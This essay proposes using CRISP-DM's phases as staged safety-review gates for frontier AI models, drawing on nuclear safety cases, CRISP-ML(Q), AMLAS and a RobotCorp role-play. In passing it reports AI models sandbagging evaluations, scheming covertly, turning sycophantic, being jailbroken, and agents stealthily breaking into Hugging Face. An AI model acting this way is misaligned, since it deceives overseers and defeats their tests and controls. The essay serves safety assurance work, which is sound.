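# CRISP-DM as a Template for Staged Safety Review of Frontier AI Models

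## What CRISP-DM prescribes and what a safety case is

CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, describes how to run a data project, from the first conversation with a client to a model in daily use. A consortium of companies published it in 2000. Data mining is the search for useful patterns in large stores of records, usually to predict something, such as which borrowers will repay. CRISP-DM divides the work into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment.

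A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear operators have written safety cases for decades, and the idea has more recently spread to developers of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. These models also go through stages, which makes CRISP-DM a candidate for deciding what safety reviewers should examine and when. No AI developer, regulator or published paper appears to have used it that way. The closest existing methods are CRISP-ML(Q), which adds quality assurance to the phases, and AMLAS, which is used to build safety cases for machine-learning components.

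### Where CRISP-DM came from

*CRISP-DM 1.0*, the official guide (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), traces the idea to three companies in late 1996. Daimler-Benz already used data mining in its own business. ISL, a software firm that later became part of SPSS, had launched a commercial data mining workbench in 1994. NCR sold data warehouses and related consulting. All three had worked out their methods as they went along. They wanted a free, non-proprietary standard partly because it would help persuade customers that data mining was mature enough to buy.

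The European Commission part-funded the project, and a Dutch insurer, OHRA, joined it. The grant ran from July 1997 to December 1998, according to *MIDA* (Mendes and Farinha, 2026), a review of CRISP-DM and its variants. The project's entry in CORDIS, the Commission's research database, describes data mining at the time as "more of an art than a well understood reliable process". The consortium also set up a special interest group of outside practitioners, which had about 180 members by April 1999, according to *Report on CRISP-DM* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 1999). The consortium tested drafts on live projects at Mercedes-Benz and OHRA, then released version 1.0 in August 2000. The foreword declares the initiative vindicated, but that judgment comes from firms that had tools and consulting to sell.

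### Phases, tasks and outputs

The guide has four levels. The top level consists of the phases, and each phase contains generic tasks, 24 in all, intended to fit any data mining project. Specialised tasks adapt a generic task to a type of situation. For example, the generic task "clean data" has different specialised tasks for numbers and categories. The fourth level, the process instance, is the record of what a particular team did, decided and found.

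Chapman and colleagues wanted the generic tasks to hold even for modelling techniques not yet invented. They also explain how to adapt the tasks by analysing the new context, removing what does not apply, adding what is missing, making the rest specific, and renaming things where that helps. Adapting the phases to AI safety follows this procedure but takes CRISP-DM well outside the field for which its makers tested it.

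| Phase | Generic tasks | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | Determine business objectives; assess situation; determine data mining goals; produce project plan | Objectives and success criteria, in business and in technical terms; requirements, assumptions and constraints; risks and contingencies; project plan |
| Data understanding | Collect initial data; describe data; explore data; verify data quality | One report for each task |
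| Data preparation | Select, clean, construct, integrate and format data | Final dataset and its description; reasons for including or excluding data; cleaning report |
| Modelling | Select technique; generate test design; build model; assess model | Test design; parameter settings with reasons; the models; model description and assessment |
| Evaluation | Evaluate results; review process; determine next steps | Assessment against business success criteria; approved models; process review; decision with its rationale |
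| Deployment | Plan deployment; plan monitoring and maintenance; produce final report; review project | Deployment plan; monitoring and maintenance plan; final report; record of lessons |

The guide's example is a bank that wants to keep customers who are likely to move to a competitor. In the business understanding phase, the analysts write down that aim and related questions, such as whether lower cash-machine fees would stop high-value customers from leaving. They set a business success criterion, such as reducing departures to a certain level. If the criterion is a matter of judgement, they name the person who will judge. Then they translate the aim into a technical goal with its own criterion, such as a level of predictive accuracy.

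Keeping the two criteria apart matters because a model can meet one without meeting the other. An accurate forecast is of little use to the bank if the customer has already decided to leave. Chapman and colleagues warn of this and suggest that predicting when customers will drop a single product may be wiser.

The guide's bank example stops at this first phase, but the later tasks apply to it readily. In data understanding, the analysts would gather account records and check whether they cover all the required cases, how common errors are and what the gaps mean. A "99" in a field, for example, may be a code for "unknown". Data preparation turns these records into the table from which the model will learn. The guide gives an example from retail, where customers who bought nothing in the past year have no purchase records, so the analyst may have to create records for them. The bank's equivalent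 would be a dormant account, whose owner may be close to leaving the bank.

In the modelling phase, the analysts choose a technique, such as a decision tree or a neural network. Before they build anything, they fix the test design, which normally means holding back part of the data from training so they can measure the model's errors on it. They then build models, record the settings and the reasons for them, and rank the results on purely technical criteria.

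In the evaluation phase, the analysts ask whether the model meets the bank's business objective and whether it is deficient for some business reason. They also review their own work, checking, for example, that they used only data they had permission to use. If the bank goes ahead, the deployment phase includes a plan for monitoring the model's accuracy and criteria for when to stop using it.

### Loops, review points and risk

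Teams can move back and forth between the phases. They may return to data preparation because a modelling technique needs data in another form, or revisit the business question after a disappointing evaluation. The guide's diagram puts the phases inside a circle because lessons from a deployed model tend to prompt new projects. Chapman and colleagues did not map every route between phases because they thought the result would be too complex to use.

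The project plan coordinates the loops. The team writes it in the first phase and revises it throughout. It lists stages, resources and dependencies, and marks decision points and review points. Chapman and colleagues call for a review of progress at the end of every phase, followed by an update of the plan. These reviews are the part of CRISP-DM closest to a review gate, a point at which named people examine evidence and decide whether work may continue, must change or must stop. The resemblance is loose because the reviews concern progress and the guide does not require anyone outside the project to take part. At the end of evaluation, the team chooses between deploying, iterating further and setting up new projects. The guide does not list permanently abandoning the model as an option, although nothing forbids it.

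The guide defines risk even more narrowly, as events that might delay the project or cause it to fail. The user guide adds events that might affect cost or results. Its examples include a competitor who gets better results first and a department that lacks the funding for the project it requested. The team prepares a contingency plan for each risk.

The CRISP-DM guide has no separate heading for harm to people outside the project. It does tell analysts to record legal, ethical, privacy and security requirements, so Mendes and Farinha slightly overstate the gap when they say that CRISP-DM leaves legal and regulatory issues unaddressed. But the guide treats these requirements as constraints on the project, and no task involves identifying who the finished model could hurt. Its appendix describes a bank that sorts credit applicants into good and bad risks and accepts or rejects them accordingly.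 A creditworthy applicant whom the bank rejected would be counted only in the model's error rate.

### How widely people use it

Claims that CRISP-DM dominates its field usually rest on online polls. *CRISP-DM, still the top methodology for analytics, data mining, or data science* (2014) reports a reader poll by the data mining news site KDnuggets, in which CRISP-DM took 86 of 200 votes, or 43 per cent, against 42 per cent in 2007. The same article calls the method unmaintained and a replacement long overdue. CRISP-DM took nearly half the votes in a 2020 poll with 109 respondents, but that poll ran on a website about managing data science projects, whose visitors presumably care about method more than most. *Implementing a Sharia Chatbot as a Consultation Medium for Questions About Islam* (2025) nonetheless cites the poll's 49 per cent as evidence that CRISP-DM remains the primary choice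 of practitioners.

A larger survey suggests otherwise. For *A survey study of success factors in data science projects*, Martinez, Viles and Olaizola (2022) questioned 237 professionals through LinkedIn in September 2021. Only a quarter knew of CRISP-DM. Only a quarter said they usually followed any project methodology, and another 29 per cent said it depended on the project. By contrast, no voter in the KDnuggets poll reported working without a methodology, which suggests that its voters were unusual. The LinkedIn sample was not random either, as Martinez and colleagues acknowledge.

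More recent figures leave it unclear how widely teams use CRISP-DM. *Leveraging XP and CRISP-DM for Agile Data Science Projects* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of responses about CRISP-DM fell between "frequently" and "always", but all 13 respondents worked in a single team. Mendes and Farinha cite a 2024 review for the claim that 82 per cent of teams use no process model, the same percentage that Martinez and colleagues attribute to a 2018 survey.

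The evidence for CRISP-DM's influence on other methods is better. *Current approaches for executing big data science projects*, a 2022 review of 68 studies, found that proposals for organising the workflow were mainly adaptations of CRISP-DM, and Mendes and Farinha describe more than a dozen variants for fields from medicine to forensics. CRISP-DM therefore seems to be a common reference point, though the share of working projects that use it is unknown. The case for borrowing its phases has to rest on how well they fit safety review.

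### Safety cases

Safety cases come from industries whose main concern is harm, which CRISP-DM leaves out. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, links their rise to a series of British disasters, including the Windscale nuclear accident, the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. These industries already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes. The inquiries after the disasters showed that complying with standards was not enough, according to the Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management*, which recommends safety cases for healthcare. Operators then became responsible for explaining why their systems were safe.

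Such an explanation has three parts. A claim is a statement about safety that could turn out to be false. Evidence is the information that shows the claim to be true, such as test results, inspections or analysis. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, gives the example of a claim that a reactor is safe to restart with its graphite in its current condition and to run for a set number of years. That claim is too broad to test directly, so the operator breaks it into narrower ones. One might be that cracking in the graphite is below a certain limit. Inspection results would then be the evidence, and in the argument the operator would have to explain why the inspected parts represent the whole core and why that limit is the right one. On this view,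 good test results alone are not a safety case, because evidence has no value until someone connects it to a claim.

British nuclear regulators also expect a valid safety case at each stage of a plant's life. At the design stage, the case consists mostly of intentions, claims and principles. Before construction, it must show that the detailed design will meet its safety objectives, and before operation, it must show that the plant as built meets them. Each version builds on the last and prepares for the next. Operators may carry an unresolved issue forward, but at increasing regulatory risk.

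None of this guarantees an honest argument. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reproduces Charles Haddon-Cave's criticisms of safety cases, made after his inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. He found that people writing safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have asked why it might not be. Operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that its safety case existed, and only one computer terminal had access to the full version.

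Even so, the practice has spread. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and list aerospace, carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings among its later uses. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring them on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

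### How developers make a frontier model

To build a frontier model, the developer first collects enormous amounts of text, code and images from the public web, licensed sources and, increasingly, other AI models, then filters the data and removes duplicates. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text by doing so repeatedly across this data. Pre-training takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that engineers can test or return to.

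The pre-trained model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, so developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They first train it on examples of good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Much of a current model's ability to work through long tasks with software tools comes from this stage.

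Testing overlaps with training and intensifies towards the end. Staff and sometimes outside experts measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with cyberattacks, and how it behaves under pressure. By then, the developer's employees and automated systems are often already using the model, which is called internal deployment. The developer then releases the model, usually with a system card, a published report on the model's tests and safeguards. The developer can still monitor, restrict or withdraw a model that customers use through its servers, but it cannot recall copies of a model once it has published the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work).

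Developing a general-purpose model clearly resembles a data project, although it lacks the bounded goal that guides everything in the bank's project. For safety cases, the sequence of phases raises the question of timing. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, observe that frontier developers and researchers have taken up safety cases since 2024 but have mostly written about the decision to deploy, which they consider too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case. Reviewing every phase would seem to answer this complaint, but they are also wary of splitting the argument into pieces such as a separate "pretraining safety case", since decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. One way to stage reviews while keeping the argument connected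 is to follow the nuclear practice of handing each stage's claims and open issues on to the next.

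## Turning a project phase into a safety review

At the end of each CRISP-DM phase, the team reviews its progress and updates the project plan, but it can do both without asking whether the model could hurt anyone. To turn this review into a review gate, the team has to add a claim about safety, evidence for the claim, the assumptions behind it, a decision-maker who can say no, and a condition that reopens the decision.

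### The parts of a review gate

The claim must be specific enough that evidence could prove it wrong. One such claim is "Training on these data will not make the model better at planning a cyberattack than our last model," although testing it may be hard. "The training data are safe" is too vague because nobody could say what would count against it.

Much of the evidence may already exist, because a team that follows CRISP-DM writes a cleaning report, records its reasons for excluding data and documents its test design. For a safety review, the team must also explain how those documents support the claim. It should list separately any assumptions the explanation relies on, such as that a small test model behaves like the full-sized one, because a later stage may be able to test them.

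The decision-maker needs the power to stop the work, and someone other than the safety case's writer should check its argument first. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the British government's AI Security Institute, describes one way to do this. The writer sends the safety case to a red team, which looks for flaws. The red team either returns it with criticisms or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back.

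Separating the red team from the safety case's writer partly addresses a concern of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose comments appear in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Greenblatt thinks writing a safety case pushes researchers to argue that a model is safe, much as Haddon-Cave found with aircraft. But a red team that starts from the writer's argument may overlook the same risks, so it should also make its own list of ways the model could cause harm.

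A recommendation to proceed, on its own, would leave out too much of what the decision-maker needs to know. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that whoever decides on deployment should know how much confidence the safety claim deserves and what the main remaining doubts are.

Buhl and colleagues give the example of reopening a decision after someone posts a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) on social media. The incident team can check whether the safety case from the model's release accounted for the jailbreak, then decide whether the safeguards are still good enough. It helps to set the condition for reopening a decision in advance, because otherwise the people who made the decision may also get to choose whether it is reviewed.

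### A sample review sheet

The sheet below is for an invented model, Heron, and all its figures are invented. Heron's developer has prepared the training data and wants to start pre-training. Heron's predecessor, Wren, was trained on unfiltered data.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Whether to start pre-training Heron on the prepared dataset |
| Claim | Training on this dataset will leave Heron no better than Wren at helping a novice make a biological weapon |
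| Evidence | A filter removed 200,000 documents that appeared to contain dangerous biological detail. A separate team had hidden 1,000 other such documents in the data, and the filter caught 970 of them. The developer also trained two small models. The one that learned from filtered data did no better than guessing on a test of weapons-related biology, while the one that learned from unfiltered data did much better |
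| Argument | Heron will be more capable than Wren in general but will have seen far less of the material that this task requires |
| Assumptions | The hidden documents resemble the dangerous ones that were already in the data. Filtering affects a model of Heron's size as it affects small ones. Nobody adds data after the review |
| Main doubt | The team tested the filter only on English documents, and 15 per cent of the dataset is in other languages |
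| Decision | Start, but leave out scientific documents in other languages until the team has tested the filter on them |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, who does not report to the head of training and can delay the run |
| Reopen if | Anyone adds a data source, someone finds a kind of dangerous document that the filter misses, or a checkpoint outscores Wren on the biology test |
| Pass on | The head of evaluation will use the first checkpoint to test the assumption about model size |

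The filter's 97 per cent catch rate does not establish the claim. If all 200,000 removed documents were dangerous, and the filter misses 3 per cent of such documents, about 6,000 remain in the dataset. The catch rate does not show whether 6,000 are enough to teach Heron what a weapon-maker needs to know. The argument therefore relies on the experiment with the two small models, which in turn depends on the assumption about size. Nobody can test that assumption on Heron until Heron is partly trained.

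The head of safety could reasonably refuse to start the run on this evidence. Approval makes sense only if the developer will test the first checkpoint and stop the run if the result is bad. If the run would have started regardless of what was on the sheet, filling it in was "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a safety argument.

### Which stages can have a gate

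A stage of AI development corresponds to a CRISP-DM phase, and suits a review gate, if it has a matching activity, an output that a reviewer can check and a decision that depends on that output. Data preparation meets all three conditions. The developer selects and cleans data much as CRISP-DM prescribes, the work produces a dataset and records that a reviewer can inspect, and the developer can delay training until the result of the review is known.

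It is easy to find an activity that matches a CRISP-DM phase, but the match proves little because almost every project involves planning, building and testing. Requiring a checkable output rules out stages that leave no records that reviewers are allowed to see. The hardest part to find is often a decision that depends on that output. For example, a system card resembles the final report in CRISP-DM's deployment phase, but if the developer writes the card after deciding to release the model, reviewers will find any flaws in it too late to affect the release.

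Developers' own policies supply some of the decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists conditions for halting deployment and for halting development. Both apply when a worrying ability emerges before the developer has suitable protections in place. It also covers the timing of evaluations, which may take place during training, before deployment and after deployment. A reviewer can attach a gate to any of these commitments. If a phase has no such commitment, it would not count as an analogue until the developer created the decision.

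### Checking each task: CRISP-ML(Q)

CRISP-ML(Q) shows how far ordinary quality control can go towards a review gate. Studer, Bui and colleagues (2020), from Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin, argue that CRISP-DM gives too little guidance on checking the quality of the work and does not cover models that make decisions over a long period in a changing environment. In *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)*, they merge business understanding with data understanding and add a sixth phase for monitoring and maintenance.

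Every task follows the same routine. The team sets out the requirements and constraints, works out the steps and asks what could go wrong. If a risk is too high to accept, the team chooses a method to reduce it and then reassesses it. When choosing data, for example, one risk is that the model will learn a shortcut. Studer and colleagues mention an image classifier that recognised horses very well because it had learned to detect a copyright tag on the horse pictures. Their remedy is to find out which features drive the model's predictions and ask a subject expert whether those features make sense.

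The success criteria work similarly to CRISP-DM's. In one example, a factory wants a model to replace manual quality checks that fail 3 per cent of the time. The business criterion is a failure rate below 3 per cent, which the team translates into accuracy above 97 per cent. Studer and colleagues add an economic criterion, such as the cost saving per part. For a safety review, overall accuracy is not specific enough as a target because it treats a faulty part that passes inspection the same as a good part that fails. Studer and colleagues say that data scientists might also work on the detection rate for faulty parts, but the minimum criterion does not include it.

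CRISP-ML(Q) is more explicit than CRISP-DM about stopping a project. Studer and colleagues advise ending or pausing the project before modelling starts if there are too few training examples. If the finished model misses its success criteria, the team may return to an earlier phase or stop the project. They also recommend holding back a final test set and having separate teams collect the training and test data.

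In the monitoring phase, the team watches for signs that the model no longer suits the conditions it operates in. The world may have changed, a sensor may have worn out, or a software update may have altered the units of a signal. The team considers updating the model when its inputs change significantly, anomalies pass a threshold, or performance falls to the minimum allowed. Each updated model must pass a new evaluation before it replaces the old one.

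These triggers resemble the reopening condition of a review gate, but they detect declining performance. A general-purpose model can become more dangerous without performing any worse, for instance when users find a harmful new use for it. Studer and colleagues address risks to the application's efficiency and success, and they state twice that they did not design their process for safety-critical systems. A safety reviewer can use their routine of moving from requirement to risk to check but needs another source for the safety requirements.

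### Building the argument in stages: AMLAS

In AMLAS, the safety requirements come from a larger system. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, wrote it at the University of York for machine-learning components of things like self-driving cars and medical equipment. Before they can use it on a car's pedestrian detector, safety engineers must have worked out how the whole car could cause harm and what it must do to avoid that. AMLAS then has six stages:

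1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the car's safety requirements fall to the detector. One might be that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must correctly locate pedestrians on or near it.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns this into something measurable, such as finding a person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. Experts or simulations then check that a detector meeting the requirements would keep the car safe. The requirements should reflect the fact that some errors are worse than others. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph, for example, is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph.
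3. **Data management.** The team specifies and collects data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It makes separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and hides the verification data from the developers.
4. **Model learning.** The developers build and test candidate models. They keep a log of their main decisions and the reasons for them.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on the hidden data. They may also prove mathematically that it has certain properties.
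6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the car and checks that the car still meets its safety requirements.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a template of claims with places for the evidence. The patterns are linked; for example, the argument that the detector meets its requirements relies partly on a separate argument that the data were good enough. The team also writes down its assumption that the requirements it received were correct, and the safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption. If verification fails, the team may have to go back and change the model, the data or even the requirements.

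Reviewers also need to know how much they can conclude from each stage. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. Data management yields datasets and an analysis of their gaps, but no direct evidence of how a model will behave. Model learning yields a model and measurements of its errors, which developers use to adjust training. Verification uses data that played no part in training, and provides the main evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar inputs. After deployment, monitoring shows how the model works alongside the rest of the system, and new data from operation can go back into data management.

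Ashmore and colleagues also warn that "validation" has different meanings in machine learning and software engineering. In machine learning it means the developers' own repeated checks during training, while in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A reviewer who reads that a developer has "validated" a model should find out which kind of check took place.

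AMLAS is harder to apply to a frontier model. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, where training examples come with correct answers, and they expected someone else to supply the safety requirements. A frontier developer could treat the model, its filters and its monitoring as the larger system, but would still have to decide which harms matter across uses that nobody has listed.

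Checking the data for gaps is also harder for a general-purpose model. For a model that recognises 43 road signs, Hawkins and colleagues combine the signs with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. The team can check which of the 16,856 combinations are missing and explain why they do not matter. Nobody can draw up such a grid for everything a general-purpose model's users might ask it to do. The hidden test data, decision logs and written assumptions carry over more easily, as does connecting the arguments from different stages.

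### The dispute over splitting the argument

It is less clear how far developers should divide up the safety case for a frontier model. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue that safety cases can help show decision-makers that frontier AI is safe. Feakins and colleagues criticise the paper's "pretraining safety case" for splitting a connected argument.

The critics' paper gives an example of how the stages depend on one another. A model may learn about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its pre-training data, which are too vast for the developer to remove every relevant passage. The developer can use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds another safeguard, such as training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. But training on human feedback can also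 make a model sycophantic, or too eager to agree with its users. A reviewer who looked only at pre-training would see the dangerous knowledge but miss the later safeguards and the sycophancy.

Feakins and colleagues' complaint about relying on late tests applies most clearly to an earlier work, also called *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024). They define a safety case as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm if the developer deploys it in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on deployment, though they say their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training.

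The complaint applies less to Hilton and colleagues, who, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, include development steps in their account of risk assessment, though in little detail. Hilton and colleagues wrote before this criticism appeared, but the post that three of them, including Buhl, wrote with another colleague could form the basis of a reply. In one of its examples, a developer updates a safety case throughout the development cycle, and engineers consult it well before release to make a decision about how to build the model, namely whether to train it to refuse requests about stealing from a bank.

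There is also a case for relying heavily on late tests. An aircraft designer can calculate how a thicker part will affect a wing's strength, but an AI developer often cannot predict what a change in the training data will do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that it is particularly difficult to predict whether and how these models will cause harm, because their workings are opaque and their uses are open-ended. If so, a careful development process is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft, and tests of the finished model are the most direct evidence available.

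But those tests may be misleading. In their post, Buhl and colleagues leave open whether future models could "sandbag" evaluations by deliberately underperforming. A model that can hide an ability during a test will find it harder to hide what was in its training data or which behaviour its training rewarded. Late tests are indispensable, but the possibility of sandbagging is a good reason to want evidence from earlier stages as well, which favours Feakins and colleagues.

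Feakins and colleagues' position on splitting safety cases is less strict than it sounds. One of them, Ibrahim Habli, also co-wrote AMLAS, which has a separate argument for each stage, and their own sample safety case divides the controls on each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment. They could reply that all these parts support one overall claim, that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. With unconnected safety cases, reviewers could approve every part without anyone checking whether the parts together support that claim.

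Hilton and colleagues could answer that someone has to decide whether to start training long before the later stages produce evidence. That decision needs its own argument, as building a nuclear plant does. Both points seem right, and they are compatible if the early argument is a first version of the whole safety case, with the gaps marked.

### What passes from gate to gate

A staged review can meet the objection by updating the same safety case at every gate. The overall claim and the threat models (specific accounts of how the model could lead to serious harm) should stay the same unless someone records a reason for changing them. Under each threat model, reviewers should be able to see the evidence from every stage so far, including any side effects of the protections. Safety engineers keep a hazard log for a similar purpose, listing each hazard and often who must act on it. Feakins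 and colleagues think frontier developers are already well placed to keep one because they run evaluations and publish system cards.

Each review should pass on every untested assumption and name who will test it and at which stage. It should also pass on the residual risk, which is what remains after the developer has done what it can, with a named person responsible for it. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training reduced scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and safety engineers call that person the risk owner.

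In British safety regulation, the owner of a risk may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues believe that this principle also helps with catastrophic risks, where even a negligible chance of the worst outcome could seem to outweigh everything else. It is unclear how much it helps, because judging whether an effort is disproportionate requires some estimate of the harm it would prevent.

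Residual risks also accumulate. Suppose that reviewers at five gates each accept a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. Someone who would accept 1 per cent might not accept 4.9 per cent, but reviewers at the last gate can't judge the total unless they receive the earlier figures. For frontier models, these figures will often be guesses, but reviewers can at least pass on the level of confidence and the main doubts, which Barrett and colleagues recommend reporting.

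Suppose, finally, that Heron's first checkpoint outscores Wren on the biology test. The assumption about model size now looks doubtful, so the developer has to reconsider its decision about the data. It could stop, or filter the data again and restart. It could also continue training and rely on safeguards, but then it could no longer base its argument for release on Heron's lack of knowledge. It would have to show that the safeguards work, and whoever decides on the release would need to know why the argument had changed. The developer should agree before training starts on which score would reopen the decision, because by the first checkpoint it will have paid for part of an expensive training run and will have a strong motive to explain the score away.

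## Before training: setting criteria for a model with no single goal

Heron's developer had already settled what to guard against, so it could choose a biology score that would reopen its decision. In CRISP-DM, a team sets its criteria during business understanding, based on what a client wants to achieve. The developer of a general-purpose model has no single purpose from which to derive a test, because people will use the model in many ways that nobody listed before training. The best available substitute is a list of outcomes to prevent. Reviewers can derive criteria from such a list, but they will be vaguer than the bank's.

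### How later phases depend on the goal

Chapman and colleagues show how a business objective becomes a technical goal with the example of a company that wants to sell more from its catalogue to existing customers. The technical goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, the customer's age, salary and city, and the price. From this goal, the company's analysts know which records to collect, what the model should predict and what to compare with actual purchases when they test it.

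The goal also affects the later phases. Analysts consider relevance to the technical goal, quality, and technical limits when they select data. They decide in the first phase how to evaluate the models, and the models that meet the business success criteria at the end become the "approved models". Chapman and colleagues want every project document to reflect the business objectives. They warn that a team that neglects these objectives may put great effort into answering the wrong questions.

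For a general-purpose model, each of these links breaks:

| What the goal settles | The bank's model | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Which data are relevant | Records of customers who stayed and customers who left | Almost any text, code or image could help with some task, so relevance excludes very little |
| What to test | Predictions of who will leave, checked against records held back from training | Performance on chosen tasks, which may not represent what users will ask for |
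| Which models to approve | Those that would reduce departures to the agreed level | Unclear, since high scores on the chosen tasks do not show that other uses are acceptable |

The bank's narrow goal keeps dangerous knowledge out of its model as a side effect, and the first of these breaks removes that protection. The bank's analysts would leave out virology papers because the papers have nothing to do with bank customers. But some users of a general-purpose model are virologists, so virology papers are relevant to it, and a developer that wants to exclude the dangerous ones needs a separate criterion.

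Chapman and colleagues concede that users of CRISP-DM often start a project without knowing the precise goal or what the data are like, and they recommend exploring the data to find out. The bank's analysts can settle on a goal before they design their tests, but a general-purpose model's goals are still open after its release because each user brings new ones.

### The developer's own goals

A developer usually wants revenue from its model, and this gives it some guidance. A company that earns most of its money from programmers will collect a lot of code and test its model on programming. But revenue cannot serve as a safety criterion, because a subscription from someone planning a cyberattack brings in as much money as any other.

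General helpfulness has a similar defect. CRISP-DM would permit such a subjective criterion as long as the team named a judge, and developers already use human raters in much this way. But clear, correct instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen are helpful to the person who asked for them. Redefining helpfulness to exclude answers that endanger other people would improve the criterion, but the judge would then need to know which dangers count, so the developer would again need a list of harms.

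A more specific commercial goal may even coincide with one of the dangers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied to list its shares in October 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is a commentator's paraphrase, but if it is right, Anthropic has a business goal towards which it can measure progress. Its safety policy also treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research as a reason for stronger protections. The same measurement could therefore count as success in the business plan and as a warning in the safety review, and a reviewer who had only the business goal would miss the warning.

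### Leaving review to each application

Companies that build on a frontier model often have bounded goals. A hospital may want to summarise patients' notes, or a manufacturer may want to write software for its robots. Perhaps review belongs at this level, where someone can name the users, the setting and the tolerable error. In AMLAS, safety requirements similarly come from a larger system. But these companies did not make the model, and their safety arguments may depend on facts that only its developer can establish.

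*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes a role-play in which this problem arose. Over 12 weeks, a team of four acted as the safety experts and decision-makers of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share workspaces with people, for example in car factories. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted a coding agent, running on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 model, to write robot software. The company already had a safety case for code written by humans, so the team concentrated on the risks that the agent would add through mistakes or scheming. The company's rules called for a very low risk of injury and for losses below $10 million.

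Engineers who buy a component often build on the supplier's safety case for it. The team tried to do the same with a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025, which argued that its model was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming. It did not fit RobotCorp's needs, for several reasons:

- **Setting.** Google DeepMind had made its claim about use inside Google, where it could assume that its own oversight was in place. RobotCorp would get the model without the oversight.
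- **Level of harm.** Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". An earlier review, which Barrett led, took it to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.
- **Gaps in the argument.** The tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) were narrow and had no measures against sandbagging. The tools and memory that a customer adds might also give the agent a capacity for stealth that the tested model lacked.

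Barrett and colleagues conclude that the safety case was really about Google's controls, although Google DeepMind presented it as an argument about what the model could not do.

RobotCorp therefore had to design its own controls. The team first narrowed the proposal from general use across the company to a coding agent for product developers. It then widened the system under review to include monitoring of the agent's code and changes to the robots to limit the damage from bad code. The safety claim would cover three months, and a new version of the model could not add code to the product until RobotCorp had validated it again. Even with these changes, the team did not decide to deploy. It made the less critical decision to invest in the controls and gather evidence for a later deployment decision.

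The trial is limited as evidence. RobotCorp had no real controls to test, and the main purpose was to try out a method for recording whether decision-makers understand a safety case. Barrett had also found fault with Google DeepMind's argument before the trial. But the mismatch of setting does not depend on the role-play, because the claim explicitly covers only Google's own use.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that frontier developers, like makers of other safety-critical components, tell customers the conditions under which a safety claim holds and the known ways the model can fail, and give them test results that help them judge how strong their own controls must be. They expect the simpler argument, that the model is incapable of serious harm, to stop working for the most capable models. They point to the stealth of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing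 models, in 2026.

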